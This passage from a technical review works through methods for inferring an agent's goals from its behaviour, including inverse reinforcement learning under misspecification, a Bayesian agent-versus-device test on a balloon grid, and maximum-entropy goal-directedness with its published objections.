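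Agents can also plan well from false beliefs. A mouse that runs into a dead end may like it there, or may wrongly think it has a door. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate the reward and the agent's beliefs about its environment together in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a high reward and over-optimistic beliefs can explain the same behaviour, so they added a prior that the agent's beliefs are fairly accurate. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a related approach to people whose limited attention distorts their plans.

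An agent that is still learning makes many mistakes early and few later, which a fixed β cannot capture. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore combines a Boltzmann policy with reward estimates that approach the true reward over time.

### Separating the planner from the goal

Instead of choosing a model of error, an observer could try to infer it along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to do this. They describe a system as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, habits and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so lack of data isn't the problem. The argument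 then runs as follows:

1. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The observer therefore needs a prior, and the natural one favours pairs of planner and reward that a short program can describe.
2. Anyone who has a pair can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, which takes only a little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
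3. Three absurd pairs are about as simple as the policy. One is a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes whatever pays most at the next step, with the made-to-measure reward of 1 for each move the policy prescribes. The last reverses both, so that the planner takes whatever pays least and the reward punishes each prescribed move.
4. The same reversal works for any pair. A mouse that seeks cheese competently and one that hates cheese but plans perfectly backwards make the same moves, and their descriptions differ in length by only a few bits.
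5. A pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

A simplicity prior therefore favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable one and gives no way to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake. We can't learn these beliefs from behaviour alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want.

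The first four steps hold for any ordinary programming language, though someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair can be written as a single symbol. The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that even the order of questions can change what people say they value. This is persuasive for humans but less so for a mouse in a gridworld. If a short planning program produced the mouse's moves, "plans well and wants cheese" may be about as simple as any other description. But the absurd pairs can contain the same program, which makes them about equally simple, so simplicity still doesn't pick out the reasonable pair.

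Critics have objected that the argument proves too much, since it would also show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions. That may be true, but it makes the problem more general and leaves it unsolved. A better reply for our purposes is that the observer may not need the true reward. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which is used to predict behaviour, from attributing preferences in order to satisfy them. Two planner-reward pairs that always give the same policy are equally good for prediction.

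Even so, a measure of goal-directedness has to distinguish between some of these planner-reward pairs. A planner that ignores its reward is what Orseau and colleagues would call a device, and a planner that pursues cheese is an agent. The measures avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as a Boltzmann or epsilon-greedy policy, and limiting which goals they consider. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these choices are normative assumptions.

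### What a wrong model does to the inferred reward

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which wrong assumptions about an agent's policy are harmless. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Epsilon-greedy agents with a small ε meet this condition, but the observer can still misjudge the values of the other actions. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent might choose among three actions worth 10, 9 and −10 with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 will infer that the best action is worth log 18, or about 2.9, more than each of the others. If the best action's value is fixed at 10, the observer will correctly rank it first but assign 7.1 to both of the others.

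To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs the agent to be a Boltzmann agent, but the observer's value of β can be wrong. If the observer instead assumes optimal play, any departure from it can make the ranking wrong.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how large the errors can be. They used a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. They proved that two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical Boltzmann policies. For example, with β = 1, a mouse that gets 0.001 for reaching the cheese and one that loses 0.001 for reaching it have opposite goals, but both move almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring the policy can reverse the inferred goal.

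A slightly wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can add 0.9Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, for any function Φ, without changing the predicted behaviour. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the same addition amounts to a penalty of 0.01Φ for entering each state. If Φ is 1,000 on one square, the penalty for entering that square is 10, which outweighs a piece of cheese worth 1. Small errors about where moves lead cause similar problems.

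Even a perfect fit does not rule this out. For any policy π that gives every action a nonzero probability, we can set the reward for each action to the log of its probability. An agent with β = 1 that considers only its next move then follows exactly this policy, since exp(log π) = π. This is the made-to-measure reward, adapted to agents that make mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a model with wrong assumptions about beliefs or discounting can match a policy perfectly and still give the wrong reward.

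These are worst cases, and they mostly depend on allowing any reward function. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters for which policies are optimal. Considering only a short list of goals on a board with known rules avoids most of the trouble in the same way. But the discount factor still affects the likelihoods. At 0.9, bumping into a wall in the starting corner reduces the mouse's discounted return by 73% as much as doing so beside the cheese. At 0.5, the figure is only 12.5%, so a Boltzmann model with that discount factor predicts that a mouse far from the cheese will be much more careless than one beside it.

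## Agent or device: comparing two explanations of a trajectory

A system can be predictable without having a goal. A mouse that always alternates between moving up and moving right is easy to predict, but its rule doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Before concluding that a system has a goal, an observer should therefore check whether a mechanical rule predicts its moves as well as a goal does. Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation.

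### Two mixtures

In their definition, a device is any function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that approximately maximises it. The observer doesn't know which device or which goal might be at work, so they average over each family:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(moves | device d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(moves | goal u)

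M_d is the device mixture and M_g is the agent mixture. The weights within each mixture add up to 1. Averaging adds little log loss, because a mixture's loss is at most ln(1/w) nats higher than its best member's, where w is that member's weight. With four equally weighted goals, the difference is at most 1.39 nats.

Orseau and colleagues then give each mixture a prior probability of 1/2 and apply Bayes' rule:

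P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The probability that the system is an agent depends only on the difference between the two log losses. This probability is 95% if the agent mixture's loss is 3 nats lower, and 99.9% if the loss is 7 nats lower.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already used Bayes' rule in a similar way. The aim was to add up the welfare of everything in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. For a given pattern of cells, Oesterheld asked how probable it is that each utility function is the pattern's purpose. The pattern's likelihood under a utility function should be high if the pattern serves that function well, but lower if many other patterns would serve it equally well. Oesterheld did not specify the exact likelihood and had no separate class of devices. Instead, a pattern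 was supposed to count as having no preferences if its probable utility functions were all constant.

### Averaging over the error rate

Orseau and colleagues' agents follow an epsilon-greedy policy, where k of the n available actions are best at a given move. Suppose a run has T moves, of which T⁺ are best and T⁻ are not. Its likelihood for a given ε is

constant × (1 − ε)^T⁺ × ε^T⁻

where the constant is the product of 1/k over the best moves and 1/(n − k) over the others. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the researchers average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The constant doesn't depend on ε, and the average of the rest is a standard integral:

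T⁺! × T⁻! / (T + 1)!

A simple rule gives the same result one move at a time. Before each move, the predicted probability of a best action is (best moves so far + 1) / (moves so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and reaches 10/11 after nine best moves in a row.

The mouse that bumped into the left wall once on its way to the cheese made four best moves out of five. An optimal mouse would never bump into the wall. The constant is 1/16 and the integral is 4! × 1! / 6!, or 1/30. Under the cheese hypothesis, the run therefore has a probability of 1/480, about twice the 1/1,024 it has by chance.

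The formula also handles constant rewards. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so the agent should choose at random, and the reward predicts its actions no better than chance.

Including values of ε close to 1 can also make a mouse that is fleeing the cheese count as pursuing it, because an "agent" with ε = 1 never takes a best action. If a mouse has one best move out of four at each step and avoids it 20 times in a row, the hypothesis that it is pursuing the cheese still beats chance by 2.7 nats.

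### The balloon grid

The test environment is a grid with walls, corridors and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A system can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters can steer it through any sequence of moves. The goal class contains four goals, one for reaching each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. The general definition allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment, but here the agents know the whole board.

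A device has much less information. Its action depends only on the direction of its last move and what is in the next cell in that direction. That cell can be a wall, be empty, or contain one of the four balloons, so six possible cells and four directions give 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are 4²⁴ of them, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. One example is "keep going until there is a wall ahead, then turn".

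Orseau and colleagues also allow devices to make mistakes. They give each context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions and average over all possible probabilities with equal weight. Again, the result reduces to counting. If the system has been in a context N times and took a particular action m of those times, the device mixture predicts that action next with probability

(m + 1) / (N + 4)

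The first time the system is in a context, each action has a probability of 1/4. If it always does the same thing there, the probability of that action rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Six identical choices in one context have a total probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 if every action were chosen uniformly at random. The probabilities start again at 1/4 in each new context, so a system looks like a device when it keeps returning to a few contexts and always reacts the same way in each.

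### Letting goals change

Chris Baker and colleagues had observed that people sometimes change goals halfway along a path, which no single goal can explain. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues borrowed a technique that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, used for data compression. It averages over every possible sequence of goals, one goal per move. With four goals and T moves there are 4^T sequences, but a short update after each move gives the same answer:

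new weight = t/(t + 1) × current weight + 1/(t + 1) × 1/4

Here t is the number of moves so far, and the current weight is the goal's probability given those moves. Suppose after 20 moves the green balloon is a million times less probable than the blue one. The update raises the green balloon's weight to about 1/84, so a few moves towards it can be enough to make it the most probable goal.

Because the chance of a change shrinks over time, a system that keeps one goal adds at most ln(T + 1) nats to the observer's log loss. Veness and colleagues proved that for a run with m changes among N models, the observer's log loss is at most (m + 1)(ln N + ln T) nats higher than if the observer had known the sequence of models in advance. For one change among four goals in 60 moves, this bound is about 11 nats. The technique did not combine well with the integral over ε, so Orseau and colleagues used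 50 evenly spaced values of ε.

### What the trajectories scored

The table gives the log losses that Orseau and colleagues reported, in nats. Lower is better.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
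| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.5 |
| Changing goals, with switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.2 |
| Changing goals, without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, by 27.7 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |

If a circling trajectory passes through four contexts six or seven times each, the counting formula gives 18.1 nats, close to the reported figure. Chance would give 34.7 nats. The agent mixture does worse than chance because heading for any of the balloons doesn't account for the moves. But an agent whose goal was to patrol would get the same result, since patrolling isn't among the four goals.

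The agent loss reported for the direct route is exactly what a run of 19 best moves would give if two directions were equally good at ten of them, ln(4 × 20 × 2¹⁰) = 11.31. The 4 comes from not knowing the goal, the 20 from not knowing ε, and the 2¹⁰ from the ties. The device mixture's loss is not much higher, because the route has long straight stretches that "keep going" predicts well. The evidence favours an agent by about 940 to 1, so an observer who started with a 1 in 1,000 probability of an agent would end up close to even odds.

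The system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough. On a grid, a suboptimal move either takes the system one step further away, which adds two steps to the route, or bumps it into a wall, which adds one. The 30 extra steps therefore imply between 15 and 30 suboptimal moves, so between 55% and 77% of the moves were optimal. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detour. In terms of the formula, a long route gives the system many opportunities to choose the optimal move, and it took most of them.

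**Following walls.** The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains this path well. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the system wants to avoid walls, but they didn't include this goal. It would probably have explained the path poorly, because almost every move in open space avoids the walls, so the goal doesn't predict that the system will go straight.

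One of the published numbers for the wall-following path must be wrong. With equal priors, the negative log of the agent's posterior probability should be 45.55 − 20.09 = 25.46, but the paper has 17.24. Circling has a smaller mismatch, 19.40 instead of 19.47, and the figures for the other paths agree. Both values for wall-following strongly favour a device, since even 17.24 nats means odds of about 30 million to 1.

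**Changing goals.** The system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent mixture doesn't allow for a change of goal, the path is a very poor route to any balloon, and the odds favour the device mixture by about a trillion to 1. If it does, the odds favour the agent mixture by even more. The same moves can therefore be classified either way with near certainty, depending on whether the observer considered a change of goal. Allowing goal changes also tilts the comparison somewhat towards agents, because the devices cannot change their rules halfway.

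When the system moves at random, the device mixture gets a posterior probability of 92%, although neither mixture predicts the moves well. Assigning each direction a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 137.2 nats on the 99 moves in the published counts, which is lower than the loss of either mixture. If "chooses at random" were a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two, its posterior probability would be about 99%. The 92% therefore reflects how the two mixtures are built more than anything the system did. Classifying the system as a device is still defensible, because a machine that ignores its input and picks directions at random is a device by definition.

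The choice of devices also affects how purposeful behaviour is classified. Suppose the system takes the same direct route 100 times, always breaking ties the same way, and the observer adds devices that take position as an input. In the 19-move example, these devices would learn the route and have a total loss of about 230 nats. The agent mixture would still give tied moves equal probability, for a total loss of about 700 nats. The system would then be classified as a device because it breaks ties consistently, even though it goes straight to the balloon every time.

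### Universal priors

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version of the method with no hand-picked devices or goals. Its device mixture includes every computable device and gives a device with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is a form of the Solomonoff prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines that prior for a string of symbols as the probability that a universal computer prints something starting with the string when its input is a series of coin flips. The same prior can be used for reward functions. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as using a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, but only this theoretical version does.

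With such a prior, devices can imitate agents:

1. Some program computes the best moves for any goal it is given. Suppose this planner takes c bits to write.
2. Adding a goal of ℓ bits to the planner gives a device of about ℓ + c bits, which behaves just like an agent with that goal.
3. The device mixture therefore gives any run at least 2^−c times the probability that the agent mixture gives it.

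So the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. If the planner takes 100 bits, the limit on the log odds is 69 nats, which would still allow the largest gap on the balloon grid. But in a programming language with a built-in planner, c might be only a few bits, and even a perfect planner would look almost as much like a device as like an agent.

Agents can also imitate devices through the made-to-measure reward. For a deterministic device, describing this reward takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the device itself. The agent mixture's score is therefore worse by at most this fixed amount plus ln(T + 1) nats for the unknown error rate.

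McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result for observers who attribute both a goal and beliefs about the environment to a system. Every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, the system might believe that any other move would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. They present this as a challenge to detecting agents from behaviour, including by the 2018 method of Orseau and colleagues, which McGregor co-authored. The result rules out tests that check only whether some goal fits. The 2018 method instead tests whether a goal is a more probable explanation than a mechanical rule. That comparison is still meaningful, but its outcome depends heavily on the priors. McGregor and colleagues say that their own framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another.

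Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows how a machine's internal states change. The observer checks whether these states can be read as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and whether the machine's outputs can be read as the best actions given those beliefs. This method does not compare predictions, and it requires much more information than a trajectory provides.

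To make it harder for devices to imitate agents, Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. In Filan and colleagues' version, a program's weight is 2^−ℓ divided by its running time, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length ℓ. A planner that needs a million steps is penalised by only 20 bits, which makes little difference on a small grid. If planning takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the penalty is 332 bits, and a system that plays well looks much more like an agent.

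The agent mixture doesn't penalise planning time, however, and Orseau and colleagues worry that everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. This looks arbitrary and penalises a real but complicated goal as much as a contrived one, but there may be a better reason for it than the one they give. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ divided by its running time. Doubling the penalty on goals would therefore treat goals and programs alike and leave planning time as the main difference. The balloon experiments don't test any of this, because they use neither prior.

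### Single choices and lucky rocks

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) see the method as a test of whether a goal compresses a system's behaviour. One of their two objections is that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is already about as short as it can be.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is always on the right. If the mouse goes right r times out of T, the agent mixture gives this run a probability of r! × (T − r)! / (T + 1)!. With one context and two actions, the device mixture gives it the same probability, so the posterior probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 50% even if it goes right a thousand times in a row.

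The objection is weaker if the situation varies. Suppose the cheese can appear on either side, and the mouse sees it and always goes to it. The device mixture has to learn what the mouse does in each context, while a single goal covers both. After five correct choices on each side, the odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour of an agent, and after 50 on each side they are 26 to 1. This fits Bennett's point that a goal is useful when it unifies different responses to different stimuli. But if the observer had included the device "go to the side where the cheese is", which is about as simple as the goal, most of this advantage would disappear and the mouse would be a borderline case, like the thermostat.

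Kenton and colleagues also object that the method depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so the method might wrongly classify it as an agent.

The rock would count as an agent under the balloon-grid formulas. Suppose the observer allows it four actions, including staying put, and considers four goals, including stopping the water, which only staying put achieves. After 25 steps in which the rock doesn't move, the agent mixture assigns its behaviour a probability of 1/104 and the device mixture 1/3,276. The probability that the rock is an agent is then 97%.

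This happens because the device mixture has to learn from scratch that rocks don't move. If the observer gives the device "never moves" a tenth of the mixture's weight, the probability that the rock is an agent falls to about 9%. That works because the observer already knows how rocks behave, but they may not know how an unfamiliar system behaves.

Kenton and colleagues would instead change the pipe and see whether the system adapts. The Bayesian method can use this evidence too, if the observer includes runs with several different pipes. Suppose one pipe is too wide where the rock lies but narrower further along. A system with the goal of stopping the water would move to the narrower part. The rock stays where it is, and each further step without moving is more evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

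## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness: definition and objections

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random. The observer assumes as little as possible about how the agent errs. MEG does not compare the goal with devices, which are mechanical rules such as "never moves". The observer therefore no longer has to decide how probable such rules are, but cannot use MEG to distinguish a goal from a mechanical rule that produces the same moves.

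### The definition

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG in a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and which of them affect which. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese and gets it, or moves away and doesn't. The utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without. The score of a policy π for a utility function U takes four steps:

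1. List every expected utility that some policy could achieve. For the mouse, this is any number from −1 to 1.
2. For each of these levels, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Check how well each of these policies predicts what π does, using the average log probability, and keep the best one.
4. Subtract the average log probability that uniform chance would get.

As a formula, this is

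MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, the sum covers all the decisions, and n is the number of options at each one.

"Most random" means having the highest causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the agent's own choices. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the environment's randomness, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so an observer who maximised it would expect a mouse to prefer slippery floors.

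Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time. With a single choice, the policies from step 2 are Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β, and the best predictor is the one that also approaches 80% of the time:

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^2β = 4 and β = ln 2

This policy's predictions average −0.50 nats, as before, and chance gets −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always approaches, β is infinite, the prediction is perfect and MEG is 0.69. (The paper labels the 80% mouse's expected utility as 0.8, but with these utilities it is 0.6.)

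Under a Boltzmann policy, the log probability of an action is β times its utility, minus a constant. The average log probability of the mouse's actions therefore depends on its behaviour only through the expected utility it achieves. The same holds over many steps in an MDP, because the soft values of successive states cancel out. A mouse that always finds the cheese on the left, but only 60% of the time on the right, succeeds 80% of the time overall and scores 0.19 nats, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on each side. Someone who knew about its weak side could predict its actions 0.36 nats better than chance. The extra 0.17 nats come from a regularity in its behaviour that wanting cheese does not explain.

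There is a simple formula if the agent either succeeds or fails and every move has a certain result. If the policy succeeds with probability p and random movement with probability q, then

MEG = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

On the nine-square board, suppose the mouse has four moves to get from the bottom left corner to the cheese in the top right. Of the 256 possible sequences of moves, 6 reach the cheese, so a mouse moving at random succeeds with probability q = 2.3%. A mouse that always arrives scores ln(256/6), or 3.75 nats, and one that arrives half the time scores 1.20. The score reflects how surprising the mouse's success rate would be if it were moving at random.

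MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer who has only a set of trajectories can average over those instead. This estimate is too high on average because the observer chooses β to fit the same data, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. If a mouse moves at random and the observer sees a single move, a β of plus or minus infinity fits it perfectly, and the estimate is 0.69 whichever way the mouse went, while the true score is 0. The average overestimate shrinks with more data, to about 0.005 nats per move after 100 moves.

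### Why doubling the utility changes nothing

MEG adapts the maximum causal entropy method. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) developed this method to infer an agent's unknown reward from the agent's average values on a list of features. The method gives each feature a weight, and the observer interprets the weighted sum of the features as the agent's reward.

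One of their tests used five noisy flights in which a simulated helicopter was supposed to hover. A method that looked for a reward that made these flights optimal produced a poor controller, because no optimal flight had the same features as the noisy ones. The maximum-entropy method produced a controller that performed at least as well as the flights it learned from.

MEG starts from a utility function, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features. It constrains only the expected utility, and it uses a separate policy for each level of competence instead of one policy fitted to the features. Ziebart and colleagues also proved that their policy has the lowest worst-case log loss of any prediction based on the same constraints. For MEG, this means that if we know only the agent's expected utility, the most random policy with the same expected utility minimizes the worst-case log loss.

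Putting the utility function straight into the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would be simpler, but the result would then depend on the units of utility. The predicted probability that the mouse approaches the cheese would be 88% with utilities of ±1 and 98% with utilities of ±2. For a mouse that always approaches, the average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, the figures that MacDermott and colleagues give. For the 80% mouse it would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance, so whether this mouse counted as goal-directed would depend on the numbers the observer chose for the value of cheese.

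MEG avoids this because doubling the utility doesn't change which policies are compared. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 is also the most random one with an expected utility of 1.2 on the doubled scale. The best-fitting β halves, and the score stays at 0.19. Adding a constant to the utility doesn't change the score either, for the same reason.

### The highest and lowest scores

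MEG can't be negative. The comparison always includes the uniform random policy (β = 0), which scores exactly 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. A reader pointed out that the proof in an early version was faulty, because log probabilities have no lower bound. The published version uses the argument above, and the result did not change.

A log probability is never above 0, so the highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this score if it is the only optimal one. For four moves with four options each, the highest score is 5.55 nats.

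MEG's upper limit grows with the size of the problem, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal. Ten independent choices by the 80% mouse give 1.9 nats, although its preference for cheese is no stronger than before. The score also depends on which options the observer includes. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 4, or 1.39, instead of 0.69 if the observer decides that it could also have gone up or down. Scores from different environments are therefore hard to compare.

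A system also scores 0 for any utility that it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the weather, all policies have the same expected utility for rain. The most random of these policies chooses actions uniformly, which is the chance baseline, so every policy scores 0.

### When the goal is unknown

If the observer has several candidate utility functions, MEG is the highest score any of them gets, so adding candidates can never lower it. The agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues averages over goals instead, so adding unlikely candidates slightly worsens its predictions.

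The observer can also name target variables and allow every utility function that depends on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases, because the scale of the utility function doesn't matter: the mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

The choice of target can change the score completely. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 when the target is the cheese. It scores 0.69, the maximum, when the target is the mouse's final position. Both scores are correct, because the mouse's moves are perfectly predictable but unrelated to the cheese.

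In a less extreme case, Arghal and colleagues put a language model in a grid with two equally short routes to its destination, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If the only target variable is whether the model reaches its destination, a preference between equally good routes adds nothing to the score. If the key is also a target variable, and we treat the route as a single choice between two options, the preference adds 0.06 nats.

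If the target variables include a system's observations and its own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the candidate rewards then include one that rewards exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative.

### Seeking and avoiding

Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores as high as one that always runs to it. The model fits the fleeing mouse with a negative β, which makes worse actions more likely.

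MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. For readers who would rather give the fleeing mouse a negative score, they suggest a signed variant, which multiplies MEG by −1 if the policy does worse than random choice.

| How often the mouse approaches | Best-fitting β | MEG | Signed MEG |
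|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The signed variant is better for testing whether the mouse wants cheese, and the unsigned one for testing whether the cheese matters to the mouse at all. When the goal is unknown, the choice makes little difference, because a reasonable set of candidate goals will include both getting the cheese and avoiding it, so the highest signed score will equal the unsigned one.

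Seeking and avoiding the cheese score the same here only because they are equally likely to happen by chance. On the nine-square board with four moves, a mouse moving at random misses the cheese 97.7% of the time. A mouse that always misses it therefore scores 0.02 nats, compared with 3.75 for one that always reaches it.

### Several best policies

The same early reader objected that the maximum score requires a unique optimal policy, which many problems don't have. An optimal mouse on the nine-square board scores 3.75 nats rather than 5.55, even if it always takes the same route, because the board has six shortest routes.

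This seems right for a measure of evidence, because a policy is more likely to be optimal by accident when many policies are optimal. If the utility is constant, every policy is optimal and scores 0. But MEG, like other measures that give higher scores to demanding goals, undervalues easy ones such as staying off one square.

In an MDP, a policy that is almost optimal scores almost as high as an optimal one, because above the level of random choice the score rises continuously with expected utility. The rise is steep near the top, though, so the mouse that errs 1% of the time loses 8% of the maximum score.

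### Performance and ability

Everitt and colleagues object that MEG and similar measures equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in capability. For a known utility function in a given MDP, this is literally true because the score depends only on the policy's expected utility.

MEG predicts each action from what the agent observes, so the observer can allow for some limits on capability by building them into the model. Suppose one mouse sees the cheese clearly but goes to it only 80% of the time, while another always follows its sense of smell, which is right 80% of the time. If the observer assumes that both mice know where the cheese is, both score 0.19. If the observer instead models the second mouse as having only smell to go on, always following it is the unique optimal policy, and this mouse scores 0.69.

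This works for agents with poor senses, as long as the observer knows about them. It doesn't work for agents that reason poorly, because the model includes what an agent observes but not what it can work out. A mouse that sees the whole maze but can't plan more than two moves ahead will get a low score even if it is doing its best. Everitt and colleagues handle this better by using separate subtasks.

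### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition with three cases in which random and optimal behaviour are the same. They conclude from the first that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. But under the formula, no agent counts as directed towards something it cannot influence.

If the grid contains no cheese, no policy can get any, so all policies have the same expected utility and score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are *equally* goal-directed there. This is true only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of a goal. A score of 0 can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that is searching hard for it where there is none. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and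 say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

**The cheese-craving stone.** A stone that can't move has one option, so it scores ln 1 = 0. It also scores 0 if the observer lists four moves that all leave it in place. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result about utilities a system can't affect may already cover this case. The rock that blocks a pipe is a harder case if the observer wrongly gives it the options "stay" and "roll away". It then scores 0.69 for stopping the water, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and only changing the pipe would reveal the error.

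In the black hole case, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we formalise the case, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. They are right that the published result might not apply, because it requires a model with no causal path from the mouse's choice to the utility. But the formula still gives 0 if both choices have the same expected utility, whichever causal paths the observer includes in the model. The score changes only if the observer considers another goal, such as falling in from the left.

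Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues could handle such cases. But in all three cases the score's numerator and denominator are both 0, so it is undefined.

### Can any measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard give several arguments for their broader claim that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One is that goals have no natural level of detail, so someone has to decide which version of "get the cheese" to test. Another starts from Dennett's idea that a goal is whatever explanation predicts a system's behaviour well. Several explanations may predict it equally well, so a measure that selects one of them doesn't identify a property of the system.

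They also argue that causal models of a single agent fail when agents influence each other. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each decides where to go partly based on what the other does. The causal graph then contains a loop, which MEG's causal models do not allow. Game-theoretic methods can get around this, but they require further assumptions and quickly become computationally intractable.

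The problem is less serious when scoring a single mouse, because the observer can treat the other mouse's policy as part of the environment. Ziebart and colleagues did something similar with three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a four-by-four grid. They fitted one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and accepted that the result might not be the best overall fit. A MEG score computed this way applies only while the other mouse keeps to its policy.

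Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system settles the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, although they concede that the choice of classifier may explain the result. That seems quite possible, since a network's weights determine how well it performs each task.

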